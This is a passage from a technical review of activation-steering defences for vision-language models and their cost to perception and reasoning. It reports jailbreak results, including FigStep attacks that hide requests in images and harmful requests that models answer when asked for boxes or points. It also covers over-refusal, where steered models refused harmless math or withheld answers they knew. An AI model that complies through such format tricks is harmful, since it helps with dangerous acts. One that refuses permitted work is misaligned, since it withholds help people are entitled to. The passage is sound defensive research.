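One reason may be that Wang and colleagues start the edit after the prompt, while the model predicts the first token of its answer from the prompt's last token. An implementation of ASTRA that follows this description exactly can't change a one-token answer. But the perception score on MME, a yes-or-no test, fell by 10% on this model, so the edit must have affected some short answers, perhaps because the model wrote more than one token.

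Wang and colleagues' tests were also unlikely to reveal a loss in a single skill. They used 100 MM-Vet questions and 200 multiple-choice questions from MMBench. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the MM-Vet score fell from 32.6 to 30.6 and the MMBench score rose from 72.9 to 73.2. They concluded that ASTRA reduces performance little on harmless inputs. That may be true of the average scores, but 100 questions divided among six overlapping skills are too few to score each skill reliably.

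### Scaling the edit to the risk

MoRAS tries to avoid these losses by making the edit very small on harmless inputs. It has three stages:

1. The model describes the image in one sentence. MoRAS adds that sentence and a safety instruction to the user's question.
2. The model generates three tokens in reply. MoRAS compares their probabilities with those of a typical refusal and converts the similarity into a risk score r between 0 and 1.
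3. The model answers the original question. For the first three tokens, MoRAS moves the last layer's activation towards μ, the average activation at the same position in replies to 50 harmful requests:

h' = h + r(μ − h)

If r is 0, the activation stays the same. If r is 1, μ replaces it completely.

Park and colleagues also tested fixed values of r on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which shows what the edit does to harmless questions when nothing limits it:

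| Risk score r | FigStep attacks that succeed | MM-Vet | Sci-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.3% | 30.5 | 69.5 |
| 0.25 | 56.4% | 30.1 | 68.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 23.9 | 65.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.4% | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Set for each input | 2.8% | 30.5 | 69.5 |

With r at 0.25, the edit does little harm but barely improves safety against FigStep attacks. At 0.5, it stops almost all of them but lowers the MM-Vet score by a fifth. At 0.75, the Sci-QA score is 3.0, far below what random guessing would score, so the model must usually have stopped choosing an answer. Setting r for each input avoids this trade-off between safety and capability because the detector gives most harmless questions a low risk score.

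Even with MoRAS, the total score can understate losses in individual capabilities. On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the total fell by only 2.0 points, but the knowledge and generation scores each fell by 5.9. This may be because the detector overestimated the risk of some harmless questions that need long answers.

### Why images and safety may share directions

When a user adds an image, the model's activations move partly along the same direction that separates safe from unsafe requests. Zou and colleagues showed this by comparing each image request with a version in which a caption replaced the image. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, a linear classifier distinguished safe captioned requests from unsafe ones about 90% of the time. A classifier trained on the captioned versions labelled about 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe.

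Blank images also moved activations towards the safe side, so the shift doesn't depend entirely on what the picture shows. The shift was strongest for harmful requests that succeeded, where its cosine with the safety direction was above 0.7, compared with less than 0.2 for harmful requests that failed.

This overlap gives a plausible route to damage. If images move activations along a safety direction, an edit along that direction also changes part of what the image added. But the overlap need not make the model worse at seeing. Zou and colleagues' method, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the image's shift that lies along the safety direction s:

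m = h(image) − h(caption)

h' = h(image) − (m·s / |s|²) s

For example, let s = (1, 0), and let the activation be (−2, 1) with the caption and (1, 4) with the image. The image shifts the activation by (3, 3). ShiftDC subtracts (3, 0), the part of that shift along s, and gets (−2, 4). This keeps the caption's position along s and the image's position along the other axis. Plain removal would give (0, 4), which also discards the caption's position along s.

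On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC cut the success rate of the FigStep attack from 62.4% to 8.5%, while the total MM-Vet score fell only from 30.5 to 30.4. The totals for ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4 also changed by no more than 0.2 points, but Qwen-VL's fell by 1.2. This suggests that most of the information these tests need lies outside the safety direction, or that the caption's value along that direction is a good enough substitute for the image's. The totals could still hide a loss in reading ability, as they nearly did with ASTRA.

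Zou and colleagues computed s from text alone, so a direction computed from text can help protect against harmful images. But not every such direction helps. When Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2-VL with a vector computed from text jailbreaks, its toxicity score under the weakest image attack rose from 50.5 to 66.7.

Han, Seol and colleagues (2026) report in *Two Birds, One Projection* that removing an image-related direction improves both safety and visual ability. They measured how a blank image shifts the last prompt token's activation at the final layer. The shifts were similar for harmful and ordinary questions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. Pushing activations further along the main direction of these shifts worsened safety and accuracy more than random noise of the same size did. In some cases the model answered "No" to every yes-or-no question.

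They then removed the 32 main directions of the shift, which form the columns of a matrix V:

h' = h − VVᵀh

A safety edit to LLaVA-1.6-7B reduced the rate of successful attacks on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful image requests, from 38.9% to 5.1%. Scores also rose from 41.9 to 44.0 on MM-Vet and from 57.2 to 63.1 on ScienceQA. In multi-task terms, this improvement on tasks the edit didn't target is positive transfer.

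The paper's own comparison weakens the idea that a single shared direction causes both problems. Directions computed only from ordinary questions lowered the attack success rate by just 2 points, while those computed only from harmful questions lowered it by more than 31. If the same few directions caused both problems, the two sets should have protected the model about equally well.

The improvement in accuracy may also come from correcting a bias in the model's answers rather than from better perception. Han and colleagues edit one activation per input, just before the model chooses its first answer token. If the unedited model leans towards "No" or a particular letter, correcting that bias would raise its score on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests. The 2-point gain on the open-ended MM-Vet is smaller, but it is better evidence of improved perception.

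### Safety when the answer is a point or a box

Many vision-language models can answer with coordinates instead of words. This is a form of grounding, which ties an answer to a place in the image. A robot or a program that controls a computer may act on the coordinates directly, so developers need to test this output separately.

Models that refuse a harmful request in words often comply when it asks for a location. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair had the same image and purpose, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a point or a box. In one case, the user wanted to know which object would roll off a conveyor belt and injure someone. Qwen3-VL-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models refused at these average rates:

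| Kind of harm | Pairs | Refused in words | Refused as a point or box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 659 | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social bias | 14,578 | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical danger around robots | 164 | 43.8% | 12.7% |

The gap may be even larger than these figures indicate. An empty answer or a box around an irrelevant object counted as a refusal, so some apparent refusals may be failures to find the target. VisionReasoner-7B's written reasoning favored refusing on 64.5% of the bias requests, but the model still marked a target in more than 99% of them.

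Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on different mixtures of examples. The results below use the direct-harm requests, and pointing accuracy comes from PointArena, a test of whether the predicted point lands on the right object:

| Training examples | Harmful, refused in words | Harmful, refused as a box | Harmless boxes refused | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 9.7% | 1.0% | 65.5% |
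| Safety examples in words only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 65.9% |
| Safety examples with boxes only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 4.3% | 68.2% |
| Both | 92.9% | 96.5% | 3.7% | 65.4% |
| Both, without examples of correct locating | 88.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 6.7% |

Safety transferred only from boxes to words. Training on examples with boxes taught the model to refuse in both formats, while training on examples in words made it less likely to refuse requests for boxes. The comparison is uneven, because the mixture with boxes had 100 refusals and the mixture in words had 20. But 20 were enough to raise refusals in words, so the smaller number alone doesn't explain why refusals of boxes fell.

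In the last row, pointing accuracy collapsed after safety training, but the model still answered most harmless questions in words. A safety change can therefore damage one output format while sparing another. The training left the vision encoder frozen, so the model received the same visual features as before. When Shayegani and colleagues repeated this run with refusals that kept the box format and gave dummy coordinates, pointing accuracy was 52.5%, so much of the collapse depended on how the model learned to refuse.

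These effects come from training, not activation steering. The four steering studies in this section scored answers given as words, letters or yes/no, so their results can't show how much steering would harm pointing or robot control. The closest measure is MM-Vet's spatial score, which fell under ASTRA on three models, stayed level on one and rose on another. It measures whether a model can describe where things are, but a model that can do this may still give inaccurate coordinates.

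Errors may also do more harm in coordinates than in prose, because a single wrong digit can move a box from one side of the image to the other, while a sentence with an odd word can still make sense. An edit applied at every generated token, like ASTRA's, could cause such an error at each digit.

Safety edits that depend on a detector have a separate problem. Shayegani and colleagues computed a refusal direction from text prompts and found that the activations for harmful requests for bounding boxes lay closer to those for harmless prompts than the activations for the same requests in words did. A detector that uses this direction could therefore miss many of the requests for boxes, and the model would keep its pointing accuracy on those only because the safety edit never ran.

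To measure how much steering harms perception and grounding, a developer could ask the model to identify the same objects in words, with points and with boxes, both with and without steering. The developer would score points by the share that land on the right object, and boxes by their overlap with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. Refusals, dummy coordinates and unreadable output need to be counted separately. A robot also needs to be tested in a simulator, because a point on the right cup can still be a bad place to grip it.

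## Telling lost perception from withheld answers

When a safety edit lowers a vision-language model's score, it may have damaged the model's perception or made the model withhold answers it could still give. ASTRA's uneven losses on MM-Vet could include both problems. A developer can often recover withheld answers by applying the edit only to risky inputs, but lost perception may require a weaker edit or one along a different direction.

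### The same question under two instructions

Gupta and Chakraborty studied withheld answers in Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision. They drew 2,000 image–question pairs from each of the benchmarks GQA, POPE and VQA-v2, the last of which contains open questions about everyday photographs. Each model answered every question twice, with only the instruction changed. The default instruction asked for a concise answer based on the image. The cautious instruction told the model to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible, and otherwise to reply that it could not determine the answer.

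| Share of questions declined, default → cautious | VQA-v2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |

The paper labels these rates as percentages but prints values such as 0.32. They must be proportions, because a later table lists the same 0.32 beside 0.63 correct and 0.05 incorrect, and the three values add up to 1.

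Some of these replies may not be withheld answers. Gupta and Chakraborty counted any reply containing a phrase such as "not visible", "unclear" or "sorry" as an abstention. When Qwen replied "Not visible" to a question about whether there was a car in the image, the reply may have been equivalent to "no". Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so replies like this could account for part of the 56%. The count also includes questions that the model had answered wrongly under the default instruction, where it had no correct answer to withhold.

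### What the visual influence score measures

To find out whether the image still mattered when a model abstained, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred each image heavily and computed a visual influence score at every layer:

V = z(clean image) − z(blurred image)

Here z is the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, for the first token of the model's reply to the clean image. Both measurements use this same token. V remained present throughout the layers in all three models, whether they answered or abstained. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the models largely preserve perception when they abstain.

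That conclusion is stronger than the score can support. In an abstention, the first token belongs to the refusal itself, such as the "Not" in "Not visible". V therefore shows that the image affects the refusal, which is weaker than showing that the model knows the answer. Suppose the question is what colour a bus is, and the bus is red:

| Invented logits | "Not" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
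| Blurred image | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Clean image, model sees the colour | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Clean image, model doesn't see the colour | 15 | 10 | 10 |

V is 3 in both clean cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. A better test would apply the same subtraction to the lead of "red" over "blue", which gives 3 when the model sees the colour and 0 when it doesn't. Visual influence can also persist but weaken, as the paper's appendix reports for the deeper layers of Qwen and LLaVA when they abstain.

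Gupta and Chakraborty provide more direct evidence that the models had some of the answers. They restored many answers to these harmless questions by intervening on refusal-related activations. On VQA-v2, Qwen's share of correct answers rose by 18 points and its share of wrong ones by 5, so it evidently had much of the information needed for the answers it hadn't given. On POPE, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, about what guessing between yes and no would produce. Either Qwen lacked the information for those answers or the intervention caused errors.

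None of this shows that perception survives a safety edit, because the model's caution came from an instruction. An instruction adds tokens to the prompt that the network processes as usual, whereas steering directly changes activations that may also carry the visual information.

### When steering causes the refusals

Gupta and Chakraborty also steered the models further towards refusal while keeping the cautious instruction. The table shows the change in percentage points for two of them:

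| Model and benchmark | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-v2 | −12 | +13 | −1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | −8 | +11 | −3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | −7 | +9 | −2 |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | −14 | +6 | +8 |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | −5 | +3 | +2 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | −5 | +4 | +1 |

On Qwen, abstentions rise by at least as much as correct answers fall. On Phi-3, wrong answers account for more than half of the drop in correct answers on VQA-v2. One possible reason is that the activations for answers and abstentions overlapped much more in Phi-3, so its refusal direction may have picked up more unrelated information.

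Steering towards refusal doesn't always reduce accuracy measurably. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, steered three vision-language models with a direction computed from questions that couldn't be answered from the image. Refusals of such questions rose by 1.1 to 15.1 points. The steered models refused none of 704 requests to describe an image, and their accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, changed by less than half a point. But describing an image is an easy test, and the direction was computed from unanswerable questions rather than harmful requests.

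### A baseline that can't damage perception

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make another version of LLaVA-1.6 decline questions it can't answer. They used the UNK-VQA benchmark, where every question has four options, one of which is "Unanswerable". One baseline adds a fixed number, or bias, to the logit of that option just before the model chooses. By then the model has finished processing the image, so the bias can't damage perception, and any correct answers lost to it were withheld.

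This makes the bias a useful yardstick for steering. The rows below pair the two at similar rates of abstention:

| Change to the model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Bias of 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% |
| Autoencoder features, strength 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% |
| Bias of 3 | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| Plain vector at layer 16, strength 1 | 22.1% | 65.1% |
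| Cautious instruction | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Bias of 7 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Plain vector at layer 16, strength 4 | 0.1% | 99.1% |

A model that couldn't see the image but still guessed among the four options would score about 25%. The bias of 7 pushed the score below 1% while perception remained fully intact, so a collapse to near zero can come entirely from withheld answers.

Steering lost about as many correct answers as the bias did at the same rate of abstention, which suggests that most of the answers lost to steering here were also withheld. A plain vector at layer 24 scored 27.3% on answerable questions, about 2 points below the bias at the same rate of abstention, while declining 53.7% of unanswerable ones. The vector could have damaged perception, or it could be worse at choosing which questions to decline. Comparing averages can't distinguish these explanations, because the two methods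 may affect different questions.

### A diagnostic procedure

A developer can separate the two kinds of loss more directly by testing individual harmless questions in four steps:

1. Run the same questions with and without the edit, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.
2. Ask the refused questions again with a list of possible answers and no option to decline.
3. Compare the logits of the right answer and the best wrong one, ignoring the refusal words.
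4. Train a probe to read the relevant visual fact from the activations, and test it before and after the edited layer.

The first step is to count refusals, because a refusal can inflate one score while lowering another. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that steering Llama 2 7B with Inference-Time Intervention raised its truthfulness score, but 31% of the steered model's answers were refusals, which the grader counted as truthful. Other score changes don't involve refusals, such as the benchmark losses that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

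Suresh and colleagues use labels that are more informative than a keyword search. They sort replies into attempted answers, refusals that cite missing evidence, refusals that cite safety and refusals that give no clear reason, and they flag replies that both refuse and answer. They also compare replies to the same question across conditions. Adding a safety instruction lowered Qwen2.5-VL's total refusals by only 1.6 points, but 6.3% of replies changed from an answer to a refusal and 7.9% changed the other way.

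### Forced choices and bias

A forced choice removes the option to refuse, but the edit may still bias the model towards one answer. For yes-or-no questions, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) separates this bias from the ability to tell the two cases apart, using two formulas from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In these formulas, z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. H is the share of "yes" answers when yes is right, and F is the share when no is right. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a positive c means a leaning towards "no". Two invented edits with the same accuracy show why this is useful:

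| | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Edit A | 50% | 5% | 72.5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Edit B | 72.5% | 27.5% | 72.5% | 1.20 | 0 |

Edit A makes the model more reluctant to say yes but barely affects what it can distinguish, while Edit B damages discrimination. Small changes in d′ are weak evidence of such damage, because in *Represented but misread* (2026), manipulations meant to change only the bias of language models also changed d′, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction.

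*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals, counting a refused harmful request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. A safety edit that moves only c makes the model refuse more of both kinds of request without making it better at telling them apart.

The logits in the third step can show damage before the score falls. For example, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer might shrink from 3 to 0.2.

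### Probing around the edit

A wrong answer does not prove that a model failed to perceive something, because a probe may still find the correct information in its activations. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen models on images that showed a different number of something than usual. The models often gave the usual number. In 49.8% of those cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe at a middle layer put more than half its probability on the true number.

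When steering adds a vector to the activations, a refitted probe can't detect any damage at the edited layer itself, so the developer has to test later layers. Suppose a probe reports a red bus when w·h is above zero, and steering adds αv to every activation. This shifts w·h by the same amount, α(w·v), on every image. If the shift is −2, a red bus that used to score +1 now scores −1, and the original probe misses it. A probe refitted to the steered activations moves its threshold to −2 and is as accurate as before. Removal, unlike addition, can delete information at the edited layer.

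Both probes are worth running at a later layer. If the refitted probe works and the original fails, the activations still encode the fact, but differently, and the model's later layers may misread it for the same reason the original probe does. If both fail, the fact is probably gone, or at least no longer readable by a linear probe. Probe accuracy at layers before the edit provides a baseline for undisturbed activations.

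Two precautions make probe results more reliable. The first is to test the probe on scenes it wasn't trained on. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) used matched pairs of images and never split a pair between training and testing, so its probe couldn't succeed by recognising a scene. The second is to compare replies of the same kind, because a probe may detect that the model is about to refuse instead of the visual fact. *TRAPSBench* (2026) handled a similar problem by keeping only questions that the model should have declined but answered, along with their matched controls. Even a reliable probe can't show whether the model uses the information it detects.

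### Splitting a 15-point tax

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly before an edit and 110 afterwards, with no new correct answers. The capability tax is 15 percentage points. Of the 30 lost answers, 22 are refusals and 8 are wrong answers. When the developer asks the 22 refused questions again in forced-choice form, the steered model gets 18 right.

| What happened to the lost answers | Questions | Points of tax |
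|---|---|---|
| Refused, but right in the forced choice | 18 | 9 |
| Refused, and wrong in the forced choice | 4 | 2 |
| Answered wrongly | 8 | 4 |

The tax is therefore 9 points withheld and 6 points lost. Counting refusals alone would have put it at 11 withheld and 4 lost.

Some of the 18 correct answers may be guesses. If the model can identify k of the 22 answers and picks at random from four options for the rest, then k + (22 − k)/4 = 18, so k is about 16.7. The split is then 8.3 points withheld and 6.7 lost. With only two options, k would be 14, and the split would be 7 withheld and 8 lost. Offering more options reduces this uncertainty.

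The sample is also small. A 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 22 runs from about 61% to 93%, so even before correcting for guesses, withheld answers could account for about 7 to 10 points. The developer should also give the unsteered model the same 22 forced choices. If it gets only 20 right, the forced-choice format may explain two of the steered model's four failures.

Probes could divide the 12 lost answers further. If they still detect the right visual fact in a later layer for 5 of them, the edit probably disrupted how the model used the image on those questions. The other 7, or 3.5 points, would be the likely loss of perception.

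## Reducing the loss and what each remedy leaves exposed

In the second-order estimate, the damage to a task depends on how strong the edit is on that task's inputs, and on the slope and curvature of the loss along the steering vector. A developer can therefore reduce the damage by weakening the edit on harmless inputs, using a detector or a constraint that makes the edit vanish there. The developer can also apply the edit to all inputs and look for a vector that changes the behaviour just as much but does less damage.

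### Steering only when a detector calls for it

In its simplest form, conditional steering is a switch. A detector scores the input's activation, and the edit runs at full strength if the score crosses a threshold. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a gate g that can take any value between 0 and 1:

g = σ(θ·h + b)

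h' = (1 − g)h + g S(h)

S(h) is the activation after the usual edit, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the usual edit adds αv, the result is h' = h + gαv, so the gate sets the steering strength for each token and layer. Learning when to steer is separate from choosing the edit, so the method works with any edit.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted the gate with only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, then steered three small models away from toxic text. They limited every method to a 5% rise in perplexity and a 3% fall in MMLU accuracy, and compared the toxicity that remained. On Qwen2.5-7B, the toxicity score was 14.2% with plain addition and 9.8% with the gate, while the MMLU scores differed by only 0.03 points. The gate also helped on the other two models, so it reduced toxicity more than plain addition did for about the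 same loss of knowledge.

Steering only the inputs that a detector flags as harmful resembles routing in multi-task learning, which sends different tasks through separate parts of a network. In the linear model of Wu, Zhang and Ré, tasks stop interfering once each has its own column of the shared matrix, and a perfect detector would separate harmful from harmless inputs just as completely. But developers usually train a learned router together with the parts it routes to, so they can adapt to each other. In steering, the model is frozen and developers usually fit the detector on its own.

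Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tried a version closer to routing, which trains the gate and the edit together on a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = L(steering) + γ L(control)

The first term pulls the activations of toxic sentences towards those of non-toxic ones. The second penalises any change to the activations of harmless control sentences. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, raising the weight γ from 0.02 to 1 raised the MMLU score from 59.9 to 60.6 and left toxicity at about 12%. At γ = 50, the MMLU score returned to its unsteered value of 60.8, but toxicity rose to 23.1%, close to the unsteered level of 25.5%. A well-chosen weight therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy with almost no increase in toxicity, which fits what Kurin and Xin found about well-tuned weighted sums in ordinary multi-task training.

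### When the detector is wrong

A switch that wrongly turns on applies the full edit to a harmless question. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier conditional method, CAST, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. With CAST, all three models scored zero on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of competition problems. In the paper's plot of the detector's scores for Llama, most of the mathematics questions fell in the range that triggers refusal.

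A standard test of over-refusal would have missed this failure. Llama with CAST still answered 90.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that sound dangerous, compared with 92.4% without steering. The detector handled alarming words well but flagged school arithmetic as harmful, presumably because neither of the groups of examples used to set it up looked much like arithmetic.

The same method had the opposite problem in tests by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues. On Gemma-2-2B, the detector fired so rarely that toxicity fell only from 18.5% to 14.1%, and the MMLU score hardly changed. A small loss of capability can therefore mean that the edit seldom ran, so developers should report how often it runs on each kind of input.

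A gate with intermediate values does less damage when it errs than an on/off switch. In the earlier example with three tasks, steering at α = 4 raised the average loss by 0.8. Suppose a switch wrongly applies this steering to 10% of harmless inputs, while a gate applies it to all of them at a tenth of the strength. The average strength is the same, but the damage grows with the square of the strength, so the switch raises the average loss by 0.08 and the gate by only 0.008.

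In practice, gated steering loses part of this advantage because it needs a higher overall strength. For one method on Gemma-2-2B, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues estimated that the right strength with gating was 2.84 times the strength without it. In the example, that would raise the damage with gating from 0.008 to about 0.065.

As more noise was added to the data used to fit the gate, its output settled near 0.5 for every token, and the results approached those of plain addition at about half strength. An uninformative gate therefore does no worse than ordinary steering, but the test doesn't cover a confidently wrong gate, which can still do worse. Gates fitted without the added noise classified 76 to 80% of 600 new comments correctly, so mistakes are common even on text similar to the training sentences.

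Images add further ways for a detector to fail. Shayegani and colleagues' activations suggest that a detector built from text may miss harmful requests for boxes. It may also treat an unfamiliar kind of harmless image as risky, or fail to separate the parts of a picture. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used their gate in an image generator to blur bananas. It mostly left pictures without bananas unchanged, but it usually failed to confine the blur to the fruit. A gate that is equally imprecise on image tokens could disturb a harmless label next to a risky object.

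### Making the edit vanish on harmless inputs

AlphaSteer has no separate detector. It computes the edit from the activation itself, using a matrix Δ that should give zero for harmless inputs and a refusal vector r for harmful ones:

h' = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues build Δ in four steps:

1. Run the model on harmless prompts and place their activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H. The requirement is that ΔH = 0.
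2. Find the directions that no harmless activation uses. These are the eigenvectors u of HHᵀ with an eigenvalue of zero. For such a vector, uᵀHHᵀu = |Hᵀu|² = 0, so u is perpendicular to every column of H. Together, these vectors span the null space.
3. Place them in a matrix U and compute P = UUᵀ. Multiplying an activation by P keeps only its part in the null space, so PH = 0. Any matrix of the form Δ = TP then meets the requirement, whatever T is.
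4. Choose T so that TP turns harmful activations into r. If the columns of H_m are harmful activations and every column of R is r, this means minimising |TPH_m − R|² plus a penalty on large entries of TP.

Take activations with two entries and a harmless sample in which both entries are always equal, as in (1, 1) and (2, 2). The null space is then the direction (−1, 1). Let the only harmful activation be (5, 6). Without the penalty, the solution is simple:

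Δh = (h₂ − h₁) r

| Activation | Edit at λ = 1 |
|---|---|
| (2, 2), harmless and like the sample | 0 |
| (5, 6), harmful | r |
| (2, 5), harmless but unlike the sample | 3r |

The last row shows that a harmless activation outside the sampled directions can receive a larger edit than a harmful one. The harmful activation lies close to the harmless line, so Δ has to amplify a small difference, and it also amplifies that difference in every other activation. The penalty limits this amplification but doesn't remove it.

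### How the constraint relates to gradient projection

The projection that Sun and colleagues apply to safety gradients has the same form, since both methods remove the part of a vector that lies in a space computed from reference data. AlphaSteer is equivalent to a change of weights, because h + λΔh is the same as multiplying h by the matrix I + λΔ. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of projection to continual learning, where developers project each weight update onto the null space of earlier tasks' activations so that the model keeps what it has learned.

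On the sampled inputs, AlphaSteer's guarantee is stronger than gradient projection's because its edit is exactly zero and so does no damage. Gradient projection still leaves the damage from curvature.

The guarantee is weaker for inputs outside the sample. Gradient projection produces an update that should do little harm to the reference task, whereas AlphaSteer still adds the ordinary refusal vector r whenever it acts. AlphaSteer limits which inputs receive the edit, much as a detector does, but nothing in its derivation makes r less harmful to arithmetic or reading at a given strength.

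### What AlphaSteer preserved

Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with adding the refusal vector to every input. The first column of scores is the average share of attacks that failed, over seven kinds of jailbreak:

| Model and edit | Attacks that failed | XSTest prompts answered | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 48.0% | 92.4% | 45 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain vector | 100% | 4.0% | 37 | 65 |
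| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 46 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 20.6% | 97.2% | 67 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain vector | 100% | 71.6% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 65 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 24.7% | 82.0% | 44 | 79 |
| Gemma-2-9B, plain vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 43 | 79 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all the safety of the plain vector and avoided nearly all of its damage to other capabilities. The mathematics scores come from 100 questions per test, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but AlphaSteer clearly avoided losses as large as the plain vector's.

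The plain vector's results also show why the choice of test matters. The vector made Llama refuse almost every harmless prompt that sounded alarming but left most of its arithmetic ability intact, and it had the opposite effect on Qwen.

### Protection depends on the harmless sample

The harmless sample contained 10,000 general instructions, 4,000 prompts from the CoCoNot data set and 900 mathematics problems. Because there are more prompts than dimensions, the sample uses almost every direction at least slightly. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as the null space. The edit on a harmless prompt is therefore small but not zero.

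The sample's coverage of a new prompt is the share of the prompt's squared activation length that lies in the other 40% of directions. On Llama, coverage averaged between 0.96 and 0.99 across layers. Removing the mathematics problems from the sample lowered coverage of mathematics prompts from 0.97 to 0.92. The scores barely changed on Llama and Gemma, but Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 95 to 91. Protection evidently extends to some kinds of text that the sample leaves out.

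A coverage of 0.92 can still leave the task-specific part of an activation completely exposed. The calculation doesn't subtract the average activation, so anything that all prompts have in common counts as covered. Suppose an activation consists of a common part of length 10 and a perpendicular, task-specific part of length 3. The common part alone gives a coverage of 100/109, or 0.92. Subtracting the average first would make the check more demanding.

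For example, the edit could damage the model's ability to read text in images. If the harmless sample consists of landscapes, pets and household objects, it may leave out the directions that represent written letters. Those directions would then lie partly in the null space, where the edit can act.

The harmful sample could make the problem worse if it includes FigStep attacks, which write the request inside the image, because most of the images with text in the data would then be harmful. The regression could learn to associate text in an image with refusal, and the edit would then affect harmless images with text, such as road signs and receipts. Nobody has tested this directly, but it follows from how the method fits Δ.

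Sheng and colleagues sample the activation at the last token of each prompt, so a developer who also edits image tokens, or tokens in the middle of a long answer, has no guarantee for those positions unless the sample includes them. Before running any benchmark, the developer can quickly check the size of the edits by measuring the length of λΔh relative to h on new inputs from each task, such as receipts, charts and requests for bounding boxes. A task with unusually large edits needs more examples in the sample.

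### The same constraint with images

Zhu and colleagues adapted the constraint to vision-language models in a method called NullSteer, and compared it with ASTRA:

| Model | MM-Vet, none | MM-Vet, ASTRA | MM-Vet, NullSteer | MMBench, none | MMBench, NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 19.4 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32.6 | 30.6 | 31.2 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.1 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 78.0 | 78.8 |

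NullSteer also resisted attacks slightly better than ASTRA in nearly all the tests. But it beat ASTRA on MM-Vet by at most 0.65 points, a difference of less than two answers, so these totals are weak evidence that NullSteer's constraint protects perception better than ASTRA does.

They also don't measure reading separately. NullSteer lowered the MM-Vet total of LLaVA-1.5-13B by 1.4 points. When Park and colleagues ran ASTRA on that model, the total fell by only 0.8 points, but the score for reading text fell by 4.3. Separate skill scores for NullSteer would show whether the constraint prevents a similar drop in reading.

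Zhu and colleagues found that scores on MM-Vet and MMBench stopped improving at about eight harmless activations, which span at most eight dimensions out of several thousand. Perhaps harmless activations share a few dominant directions, and protecting those is enough for most questions. The two total scores may also be too coarse to show what the other directions contribute.

### When the sample is too small

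A later comparison gave AlphaSteer much less data. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted it for their toxicity task, where each set contained 32 sentences. The table uses the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as before, and the last two columns give the loss in MMLU points:

| Model | Toxicity, none | Toxicity, AlphaSteer | Toxicity, gated addition | MMLU loss, AlphaSteer | MMLU loss, gated addition |
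|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% | 6.9% | 3.5% | 0.2 | 1.3 |
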